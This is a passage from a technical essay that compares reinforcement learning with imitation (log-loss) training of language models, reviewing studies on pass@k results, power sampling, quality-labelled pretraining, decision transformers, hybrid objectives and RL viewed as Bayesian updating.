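| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On Omni-MATH, RL nearly tripled the model's accuracy on one try, but the number of problems it could solve in 256 tries fell by about 43. Longer training also brought diminishing returns. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems but only from 25.1 to 28.3 per cent on the test problems. Much of the later improvement was therefore specific to the training problems.

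Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters, in Llama 3.1 8B, and on programming and visual problems. With 128 tries per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model outperformed its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results to GRPO.

The starting models could also solve almost every problem that their RL-trained versions solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that the RL-trained version solved. In one stretch of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

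Lucky guesses could inflate the AIME figures, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution was valid. Guessing is less likely to have inflated the programming results.

RL can make a model lose solutions that it rarely samples. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and gets eight attempts per round, it will succeed in only about 8 per cent of the rounds that include the problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems push the model towards whatever works on those, so an unusual approach that works only on the hard problem can disappear before RL rewards it. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, but this was only part of the cause. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's,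 it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 by fine-tuning on its solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. In this comparison, likelihood training extended what a model could do and RL did not, the reverse of what a sceptic about log loss would expect. Like other distillation results, though, this is weak evidence about human demonstrations, because R1 had itself been trained with RL.

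These were modest RL runs on small models, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the outcome. The base model's advantage helps only users who can check the answers.

### Sampling the base model more cleverly

A fairer test of the elicitation claim would need no checker. Karan and Du (2025) looked for one in *Reasoning with Sampling* by examining how RL changes a model's probabilities. If RL only "sharpens" them, making likely answers even more likely, a user could do the same to the base model directly. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$, here 4, and samples from the resulting distribution.

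Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model begins an answer with "Let" 40 per cent of the time and then always continues in the same way. It begins with "First" the other 60 per cent of the time, followed by one of six equally likely continuations, so each of those six answers has a probability of 10 per cent. With a power of 2, "Let" gets a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$ and "First" gets $6\times0.1^2=0.06$, so the model starts with "Let" 73 per cent of the time. At the matching temperature of 0.5, the weights are 0.16 and $0.6^2=0.36$, so it starts with "Let" only 31 per cent of the time. Power sampling can therefore favour an opening that leads to one confident answer when a low temperature would favour one that leaves many options open.

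Karan and Du approximate these weights because nobody can list every complete answer to calculate them. In their method, the model writes a block of 192 tokens, then rewrites the text from a random earlier point. The method compares the two versions' probabilities. It always keeps the new version if the comparison favours it, and sometimes keeps it otherwise. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The RL version was trained on problems like those in MATH500. HumanEval tests programming, and GPQA has multiple-choice science questions.

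| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature gave two-thirds of RL's gain, and power sampling gave 87 per cent. Published comparisons that sample the base model at its default temperature therefore exaggerate what RL adds. The programming result is less impressive than it looks, because the RL training used only maths. In one of the three models that Karan and Du tested, GRPO reduced the HumanEval score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent, so power sampling was compared with a poor RL run there.

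*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reproduced the effect and found that power sampling also helps a model already trained with GRPO, but by less. The smaller gain is to be expected if RL had already done some of the sharpening.

But power sampling fares much worse on hard problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model, with ordinary sampling already at a fairly low temperature. On MATH-500, the base model scored 71.1 per cent with ordinary sampling, 73.5 with power sampling and 84.4 after RL. On AIME 2024, the scores were 10.0, 9.6 and 23.1 per cent.

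Long answers seem to be the obstacle for power sampling. On AIME, it nearly doubled the share of responses that reached no final answer, from 12 to 22 per cent, and the share that ended in repetition, from 7 to 13 per cent. Favouring probable text leads to repetition here, as it did with GPT-2.

Power sampling also takes more compute to use. Karan and Du's version generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, which they compare to one pass of GRPO over a set of problems of the same size. The maths collection they trained on has 7,500 training problems, so a service that answered a million questions a day would use as much compute on sampling in 11 minutes as one pass of RL would take, and as much as 100 passes in less than a day. There are now faster methods. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrates the rewriting on places where the model is uncertain and reports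 speedups of up to 12.6 times, with similar or better accuracy in most tests.

### Good models close to the base model

Power sampling leaves the model's weights unchanged, while Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, changed them at random. Their procedure, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, adds a little random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy on a set of training problems. It keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. With equal training compute, RandOpt matched or beat GRPO and PPO in most tests, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included maths, programming, story writing and chemistry.

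Random search works only if good solutions are common. Gan and Isola measured how often a random change improved a model's score by a given margin, and the share rose steadily with model size. A change that helped with maths often hurt chemistry, and this specialisation also increased with model size. In a toy version, they trained a small network to continue curves. Good solutions lay nearby when the network had been pretrained on many kinds of curve, but random changes achieved nothing without pretraining.

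However, RandOpt is itself a crude form of task training, because it picks the copies by their scores on the task. The comparison also gave RandOpt 50 answers to vote over, while the RL-trained models usually had one. Gan and Isola attribute part of the gain to better formatting, which they say is also true of some of the methods they compared it with. The experiment does support the view that pretraining had already supplied most of the ability the tasks required, and that almost any method that uses a score could add the rest. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) gives a complementary explanation, which is that a single number per attempt is enough to guide the search if only a few directions in weight space matter for a task.

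### Learning when to use a known move

A mathematician who is stuck can check an earlier result, go back and try something else, or set a smaller goal. A base model has seen people do all these things. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether RL teaches new moves or a better sense of when to make them:

1. They recorded a reasoning model's internal activity as it worked, and had a small network sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of move.
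2. For each kind, they trained a vector which, when added to the base model's activity, pushes it to make that move.
3. They let the base model write. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

When the reasoning models had trained by RL alone, the resulting hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap between base and reasoning models, and needed intervention at only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. When the reasoning models had instead learned by distillation from R1, the hybrids closed only 11 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

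The 76 per cent figure is more reliable than the 11 per cent. The hybrid used too few vectors to copy whole solutions, although the vectors were trained on the reasoning model's text and may have passed on some of its habits. The 11 per cent is harder to interpret because distillation may have taught the model new ways of reasoning, or may have changed it in some way that a few vectors can't capture.

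Zhang and colleagues found further evidence that timing matters. Their RL-trained model started its answers with "Alright" and wrote "Wait" about six times per response, while the base model rarely did either. Over 120 AIME problems, forcing the base model to start with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about a third of RL's gain, but inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut it to 4.5 per cent. The two models disagreed at about 4 per cent of positions, and using the RL-trained model's preferred token at those positions brought accuracy to 18.4 per cent. The RL-trained model itself scored 19.3 per cent. The Qwen team had found similar results when swapping tokens in older models.

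Few of these swaps look like reasoning moves. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct solutions to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three-quarters of the changed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Alright" and "Wait" made up under 3 per cent. Knowing when to stop and check is therefore at most part of what RL teaches, and many of the useful choices it teaches are too small for a reader to name.

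### Evidence for new abilities

The best-known opposing result is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues ran RL for much longer than usual. They report that their trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed "regardless of the number of attempts". They conclude that long RL on unfamiliar tasks can find solutions absent from the base model.

However, no experiment can show that a model would never solve a problem. The curves in *ProRL* stop at 256 attempts, and a model with a 1 per cent chance of success still has an 8 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. More failures would lower the plausible success rate, but not to zero. On long problems, a model can have considerable ability even if its success rate is practically zero.

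If a problem takes 20 consecutive steps and the base model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem once in $10^{20}$ attempts, too rarely for any experimenter to observe. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 95 per cent, the model solves the problem $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 per cent, of the time. On a pass@k curve, this looks like a new ability, although RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

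Both descriptions are accurate, and which is more useful depends on what the user can check. If a program can check each step, the base model needs about 10 tries per step, or 200 single-step tries in all. If the user can check only the final answer, no practical number of attempts is enough, and the elicitation claim is true for that problem.

The example also suggests why long training might succeed where short training doesn't. At the start, RL can't learn from 20-step problems because the model never solves one. But the model solves two-step problems 1 per cent of the time, which is enough to learn from. Once practice on short problems has raised its success rate to 50 per cent per step, it solves five-step problems 3 per cent of the time, and at 80 per cent per step it solves 20-step problems about 1 per cent of the time. A developer who stops early, or trains only on problems of one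 difficulty, would just see RL sharpen skills the model already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues make the related argument that models learn new skills in RL by composing old ones.

Other evidence on this side is weaker. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that RL-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B stayed well ahead of the originals as the number of tries increased, and interpreted this as a sign of stronger reasoning. But it stopped at 16 tries, and the gap was already narrowing for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model didn't catch up until somewhere between 128 and 256 tries.

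In the same experiment, with 256 tries at each AIME problem, the base model solved 61.6 per cent, the RL-trained model 61.4 per cent, and the hybrid that took about 4 per cent of its tokens from the RL-trained model 67.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues are fairly confident that the hybrid beats the RL-trained model, but less confident that it beats the base model. Random guessing would solve 23 per cent in 256 tries, so luck accounts for part of each score. With a larger pair of models, the scores were 68.3, 66.8 and 72.5 per cent, in the same order. If the pattern holds, what a model learns from RL is useful even on problems the RL-trained model fails, and the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues saw is a side effect that better methods could avoid.

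These studies all used open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters. The leading laboratories' models of late 2026 have had far more RL, much of it on long tasks with tools, where the 20-step example suggests RL would make the most difference.

### Bits of selection

The July 2026 argument that models owe most of their abilities to imitation had a second version, which counts "bits of selection". If a stage of training raises the chance of success at a task from $p$ to $q$, it contributes

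$$\log_2\frac{q}{p}\ \text{bits}$$

A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular 21-token answer about once in $10^{99}$ attempts. If an untrained model succeeds once in $10^{100}$ attempts, pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, and RL raises it to 90 per cent, then pretraining contributes 322 bits and RL about 10 ($\log_2 900$).

Unlike the bits per token discussed earlier, which measure how much information flows into the model, bits of selection measure the outcome of training, so they don't depend on how efficiently each kind of training uses its data. RL does contribute more on long tasks, with 65 bits instead of 10 in the 20-step example. But a 20-step solution is also much longer than 21 tokens, and 65 bits is small compared with the roughly 31,000 needed to select one particular 2,000-token program at random.

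The usual objection is that the last few bits can matter most. Someone who knows five digits of a six-digit safe code has 16.6 of its 19.9 bits, but the safe is still locked. A model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time is of no use to most people, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time could do a job. The other 10 bits make that difference, so the 322 bits have almost no practical value without them.

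The safe also shows the limits of the objection. Someone who knows five of the six digits can open it in at most ten tries, because the door shows whether a guess is right. Likewise, a user with a reliable checker can replace RL's 10 bits with about 1,000 attempts, but nobody could replace pretraining's 322 bits this way. So the number of bits is a fairly good measure of how hard it would be to do without each stage, but not of how useful each stage is to someone who already has the other.

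By training only 13 numbers, Morris and colleagues showed how much a few bits can do, and Gan and Isola's procedure sometimes needs even fewer bits. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits, but a single copy, which takes only 12 bits to choose, did reasonably well on some tasks.

### RL's share of training compute

RL accounted for a small share of the compute used to train R1-Zero. If the model's 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, RL covered 53 billion tokens, about 0.4 per cent as many as pretraining. Each token takes more compute in RL, since the model has to generate the text as well as learn from it, but pretraining still used most of the compute. In 2026, outside guesses of RL's share of training compute at the leading laboratories ranged from about a fifth to more than half.

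Suppose the true figure is a fifth. A sensible developer moves compute between pretraining and RL until an extra hour of either would improve the model equally, so the split reflects the benefit of the last hour of each, not their overall contributions. Pretraining has strongly diminishing returns. By one common estimate, ten times the compute removes only about 11 per cent of the loss that training could still remove. A laboratory that has already done a lot of pretraining can therefore gain more from additional RL, even if pretraining supplied nearly all of the model's abilities. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in chess, where the best share of compute for RL grew with the total compute budget.

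The spending on RL is evidence against a strong defence of imitation, which holds that demonstrations could give the same improvement for less money. If they could, developers would buy demonstrations instead. Developers use distillation where they can because it is much cheaper than RL, but it requires a teacher that already has the ability. A laboratory with the most capable model has no such teacher and would have to pay experts for demonstrations, which can make RL cheaper even though it takes more compute. Developers apparently still buy expert reasoning for fine-tuning, which suggests that they see it as a complement to RL.

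### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, language models settled open problems in mathematics. Among them were the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map defined by polynomials has an inverse also defined by polynomials. The answers were not in the training data, so a model that starts by imitating people can discover things people didn't know. These results are the strongest evidence for combining likelihood training with task training.

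They don't show how to divide the credit between human text and RL. Those who credit human text point out that mathematicians can follow a result like the one on unit distances using concepts they already have, whereas AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero developed their own knowledge of their games from scratch. On this view, the models learned two centuries of mathematics by imitation and added one more step. Those who credit RL can answer that most human discoveries also add one step to existing knowledge. A long proof also resembles the 20-step problem, where a model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time would almost never finish.

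Suppose a model trained only on text would find a certain proof once in a million attempts, a model trained only by RL would never find it, and a model trained on both would find it half the time. Removing either kind of training would eliminate all or nearly all of the success, so any division of the credit into percentages that add up to 100 would be arbitrary.

A laboratory could still measure what RL added by giving a copy of its model from before RL the same problem, the same tools and a program that checks proofs. If the earlier copy found the proof after a million attempts, RL had made the discovery practical by reducing the number of attempts needed. If the copy never found the proof, the laboratory could test it on the individual steps to find out whether it lacked an idea or only the reliability to combine 20 steps.

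## Objectives that lie between log loss and task reward

A single objective can combine copying people with training for reward, so a developer doesn't have to choose between them or do one after the other. For example, the model can predict human text that carries a quality label, or be rewarded for reasoning that makes human text easier to predict. These hybrids also help locate the source of the gap between the two approaches, because some keep log loss and add information about quality, while others keep the human text and change how the model learns from it.

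### Text with a quality label

On the 60/40 question, a perfect imitator is right 60 per cent of the time. Suppose the developer writes "good" before every correct answer in the training data and "bad" before every wrong one. The model then minimises log loss by always answering correctly after "good" and wrongly after "bad". A user who adds "good" to the prompt gets the right answer every time, as with a model trained for reward. The model is still trained only to predict text, but someone has to label the answers.

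In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues used such labels throughout pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to reduce offensive language, personal details such as phone numbers, or breaches of a style guide for Python code. A program scored each sentence or line of the training text, and they put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it depending on whether the score passed a threshold.

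An automatic classifier gave text from the ordinary model an average offensiveness score of 0.0141. Text that the labelled model wrote after a "good" marker scored 0.0011, or 92 per cent less. The same classifier had labelled the training text, so part of the improvement may be specific to that classifier. Both models became more offensive when another model searched for prompts that would elicit offensive text, though the labelled one remained far less offensive after ten rounds.

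The obvious alternative to labelling bad text is to filter it out. Korbak and colleagues found that this also worked well, but in their tests on personal details and code style, it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. With labels, the model can still learn grammar and facts from an offensive sentence without producing one later. The labelled models were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at writing working programs, where filtering did better than labelling.

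Labels also worked best when they were included from the beginning of training. On personal details, the model trained with labels throughout scored 0.0013, while models given labels only after some ordinary pretraining scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. This suggests that a model trained to imitate text has trouble unlearning what it has already copied, at least at this size.

### Asking for a higher score

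A label can also be a number. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied this idea to recorded attempts at video games and simulated robot tasks. Before each action in a recording, they inserted the total reward that the player went on to collect from that point:

$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i$$

The model learns to predict the action from this number and what has happened so far. To use the model, someone enters the score they want, and the program subtracts each reward as the model earns it. The method matched or beat leading offline RL methods, which also learn from stored attempts without making new ones. Amin and colleagues used a simpler version when they gave their espresso robot the "better" label.

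*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that people generally set the starting target above the highest possible return, to push the model towards its best behaviour. No example in the training data achieved such a score, so training doesn't determine what the model will do when asked for it.

Suppose every recorded player of a two-part game scored 1 point. Half did well in the first part and failed the second, and the others did the reverse. If the user asks a decision transformer for 1 point and it opens well, its remaining target drops to 0, and it copies the players who failed the second part. A target of 2 would fix this, because 1 point would remain after a good opening. But no recording starts with a target of 2, so the model has to guess how to open. An RL method that estimates the value of each position can learn to combine the two good halves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026),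 a textbook, calls this problem of "trajectory stitching" the central limitation of decision transformers.

Luck causes a different problem when actions are labelled with the results that followed them. Suppose that in a casino's records, the only people who left with 36 times their money had bet it all on a single number at roulette. A model trained on these records and asked for that return will do the same, although on a European wheel it will lose 36 times out of 37. The problem is that the result that followed an action can be very different from the action's average result. A developer can avoid this by labelling actions with an estimate of their average result, but must first obtain that estimate, and learning it is a large part of what many RL algorithms do.

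Labels therefore remove much of the disadvantage of copying mixed data, but they can't add behaviour that the data lacks. If a model trained on labelled amateur games of Go is asked for a winning move, it gives the kind of move that winning amateurs play.

### Keeping only the successes

To go further, the model has to produce some of the data itself. The simplest way is to sample its attempts at each problem, discard the failures and fine-tune it on the rest with log loss. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes a well-known version, Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), alongside the policy gradient and GRPO. DeepSeek used the same idea to prepare data for R1.

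Filtered fine-tuning is very close to a policy gradient. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no baseline, the policy gradient for $N$ attempts at a problem is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{successes}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Failed attempts contribute nothing to the policy gradient because their reward is zero. The first small step is therefore the same as in log-loss training on the successful attempts. Adding a baseline makes the policy gradient also lower the probability of failed attempts, but doesn't change the average update.

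The two methods start to differ after the first step. A policy gradient method draws new attempts as the model changes, whereas filtered fine-tuning may take thousands of steps on one batch of attempts. By the end, the model may have memorised those attempts, or changed so much that they no longer resemble what it would produce. Repeating the cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning more often makes the two methods more similar.

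They can also differ in how they balance problems. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of two problems and solves the first problem 50 times and the second once. If the developer pools all 51 solutions, the easy problem supplies 50 of them, which is the same balance as in the policy gradient. If the developer keeps one solution per problem, both problems count equally. This choice changes the training objective, as the mathematics of maximum likelihood RL will show.

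### Comparing passages instead of tokens

Filtering requires a way to recognise success. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, proposed a method that trains on the model's own attempts but needs only human text. They call it energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT). It works as follows:

1. Take a passage of human text and cut it off at some point.
2. Have the model write several continuations, each 8 tokens long.
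3. Run the human continuation and the model's own through a frozen copy of the original model, and record the activity in its middle layers. This gives a list of numbers, or features, for each text, which reflect its meaning and structure as well as its wording.
4. Reward each continuation for how closely its features resemble those of the human one, and apply a policy gradient.

Writing $\phi(y)$ for the features of the human continuation and $\phi(\hat y_j)$ for those of the model's $j$-th attempt out of $n$, the basic reward is

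$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y)\;-\;\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k)$$

The first term is high when an attempt resembles the human text. The second subtracts the attempt's resemblance to the model's other attempts, which stops the model from writing the same safe continuation every time. In the experiments, Jelassi and colleagues also rescaled the features to keep a few from dominating, and usually added some ordinary log loss.

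An experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on 100,000 programming questions with reference solutions. RLVR rewarded code only if it passed all its tests, and EBFT did not use the tests. The table shows the best results for each method.

| Training | Solved in 1 try | Solved in 16 tries | Log loss per token on new solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
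| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.5% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| RLVR | 51.0% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLVR | 52.9% | 74.9% | 0.389 |
| EBFT | 51.0% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

EBFT matched plain RLVR on a single try and beat it with 16 tries, although RLVR was about 2 points ahead on a single try when it started from a fine-tuned model. EBFT also reached a lower log loss than supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on log loss. Fine-tuning therefore fell well short of the lowest loss this model could reach on new text, so the choice of log loss as a target can't fully explain its poor score. Jelassi and colleagues ran every method for two passes through the data, but EBFT is slower per update, so fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap if given the same amount of compute.

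When trained on raw Python from GitHub, which has no tests to provide a reward, EBFT solved 52.4 per cent of problems on one try, compared with 46.7 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. Their log losses were almost identical, at 0.499 and 0.501, so this is another case where models with similar loss differed in ability. In translation, RLVR used BLEU as its reward and scored highest on BLEU when it followed supervised fine-tuning, while EBFT did better on COMET, a different automatic measure.

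These results count against the idea that human text provides too poor a training signal to compete with a verifier. But the largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and 8 tokens are far fewer than the thousands R1-Zero learned to write before answering. The experiments don't show whether EBFT could teach a model to reason at that length. EBFT also still trains models to match what people wrote, so it has no direct way to favour solutions better than theirs.

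### Rewarding thoughts that predict the text

People rarely write down all the thinking behind a sentence. A model could generate that thinking and be scored on how well it then predicts the sentence. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before guessing the next token of a maths text. The model made eight attempts at each token, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the guess matched the text and 0 otherwise. They skipped tokens that were easy for a small model to predict.

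After 1,000 steps, the model guessed 23.75 per cent of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.43 per cent for the original model without reasoning. After a short round of RLVR, it scored 58.3 per cent on a set of reasoning questions, compared with 52.7 per cent for the original and 13.0 per cent for a copy that had trained on the same text with ordinary log loss.

The starting model makes that last comparison hard to interpret, although the result looks very bad for log loss. Dong and colleagues began with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which already reasoned at length. Training it to copy finished solutions to a few thousand maths problems probably disrupted that behaviour. The experiment therefore tests the method as further training for a reasoning model rather than as a replacement for pretraining, despite the method's name. The reward also favours always guessing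 the most common continuation, whereas log loss trains the model to assign probability to the others too.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, made the reward depend on log-probability instead. If $c$ is the model's thought and $x_t$ the token that comes next in the text, the reward is

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},c)-\log \bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\bar p$ is a slowly updated copy of the model and predicts without thinking. A thought that raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.3 gets a reward of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and one that lowers it gets a negative reward. On average, the reward equals the amount by which the thought reduces log loss. The model is therefore trained with RL to reduce log loss on ordinary text.

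RLP trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 170 million tokens of text. Because the model writes long thoughts, this took as much compute as ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, about 35 times as many. With equal compute and the same kind of text, RLP averaged 43.4 per cent on a set of maths and science benchmarks, compared with 38.0 for ordinary training. RLP still averaged 42.1 when trained on web pages. In another test with matched compute, it scored 42.9, compared with 35.7 for Dong and colleagues' method.

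Much of this advantage disappears after further training. On a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP was 18.5 points ahead before supervised fine-tuning and RLVR but only 2.8 points ahead afterwards. RLP probably teaches the model to think before answering, which the later stages would mostly have taught it anyway.

### The same target, with and without reasoning

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, come closest to separating the effect of log loss from the effect of letting a model reason. They let a model reason, then rewarded it with the log-probability it gave to the reference answer, without using a program to check the model's own answer. For comparison, they trained the same model by log loss to give the reference answer immediately, and by ordinary RL that rewarded correct answers. The results are for Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct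 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Correct, most probable answer | Correct, sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss on the answer, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Log-probability of the answer as reward, after reasoning | 56.8% | 44.2% |
| Correctness as reward, after reasoning | 55.9% | 55.4% |

The first two rows use the same human data and nearly the same target, but one score is three times the other. So on these problems, ordinary fine-tuning was held back mainly because it gave the model no reasoning to learn from and no chance to generate its own. Replacing log-probability with correctness made almost no difference to the most probable answer.

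The choice of objective did matter when the model sampled its answers. A model trained on log-probability spreads its probability over several answers, because the loss is very large when the reference answer gets almost none. Taking the most probable answer fixes this, as it does in the 60/40 question.

The result did not extend to long answers. On written proofs, the model's reasoning shrank from about 226 tokens to 5, and its predictions became no better than those of ordinary fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter reasoning went with better predictions at the start of training, which would push the model to stop reasoning before it could learn to reason well. Forcing the model to keep reasoning made the results worse. They note that an earlier study beat fine-tuning on long answers after about ten times as much training, so too little compute may be part of the problem.

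Rewarding the probability of the reference answer, rather than its logarithm, fails on long answers because the reward becomes too small to learn from. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is about $6\times10^{-61}$. The log-probability is about −139, and any improvement changes it noticeably. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also finds log-probability more practical for long references.

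### RL as Bayesian updating

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, as Stiennon and colleagues did for summaries. The model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

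Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL Penalties Is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* that this is Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, the belief held before seeing the evidence. The factor $e^{R/\beta}$ acts as the evidence, and the trained model is the updated belief.

In the 60/40 question, suppose the correct answer earns 1 and the mistake earns 0. With $\beta=1$, the correct answer's weight becomes $0.6\times e\approx1.63$ while the mistake's stays at 0.4, so the trained model is right 80 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.5$ it is right 92 per cent of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$ practically always. If there are several correct answers, they keep their original proportions, which training on expected reward alone would not ensure.

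As $\beta$ approaches zero, the solution becomes the starting model with its failures removed. A perfect model trained on labelled text produces the same distribution when the user asks for "good". A user can also sample from this distribution without any training, by drawing answers from the starting model until one passes a check. This takes 1.7 attempts on average if the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a million if it succeeds once in a million tries.

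The Bayesian formula describes where training should end, but not how to get there. It therefore doesn't settle whether RL only brings out what imitation has already learned, though it seems to favour that view. At $\beta=0.05$, the ideal trained model would give a probability of 99.8 per cent to a solution whose prior probability was one in a million, yet an RL run that makes a few thousand attempts will most likely never sample it. A developer can reach it by training the model on easier problems first, as in the 20-step example, so whether the model learns the solution depends on the route training takes.

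### Checking and generating

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* why RL should help when its reward comes from human preferences, since DPO can fit the language model to the same preferences directly. Training a reward model first can only lose information about those preferences, and sampling more text from the language model can't add any.

They prove that, under ideal conditions, both routes end at the same model. The simplest case works like this. Use a language model's own log-probability as its score for a summary, and predict that people prefer summary 1 to summary 2 with probability

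$$\sigma\bigl(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\bigr),\qquad r(y)=\log\pi(y),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the model gives the first summary three times the probability of the second, it predicts that 75 per cent of people will prefer the first. If we then use the best-fitting $r$ as the reward in RL with a bonus for variety, the optimal model gives each summary a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which is $\pi(y)$ again.

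The proof assumes that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences, and that training finds the best fit at each step. It applies to the likelihood of people's choices between answers, so it doesn't show that imitating human text is equivalent to RL, because such text doesn't record which answers people would reject.

In practice, the two routes gave different results when Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both routes used DPO, so only the data differed. The direct route used the human preferences. The other trained a reward model on the same preferences, sampled 25 summaries of each post from the language model, and used the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new pair. The second route's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of preference data.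 Nearly tripling the number of posts hardly raised it further, so extra sampled data alone doesn't explain the gap.

Their explanation is that checking is often easier than generating. The rules of Sudoku fit in a sentence, and anyone can check a finished grid in a minute, but solving a hard puzzle takes much longer. A learner who sees pairs of good and bad grids might work out the rules from a few examples, but would need far more to learn to solve puzzles directly. On this view, the reward model learns the simple rule, and RL then does the computation needed to turn it into behaviour.

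This predicts that RL's advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as generating, and Swamy and colleagues tested that in two ways. When summaries were only two words long, RL gained about 1 point at most. When summaries were scored by how many words they shared, in order, with a hidden human-written one, RL gained nothing. To check a summary this way, a model would in effect have to know the human version, in which case it could write it out. They also found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked good summaries about as well as a larger one, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

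Both results could have another explanation. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, which leaves little room for improvement by any method. In the other, the reward model may have been inaccurate, and any theory in which RL needs an accurate reward predicts the same failure. The proposed explanation also implies that the gap should close with enough preference data. The gap did not shrink over the range tested, which the paper attributes to summarisation needing much more data than was available.

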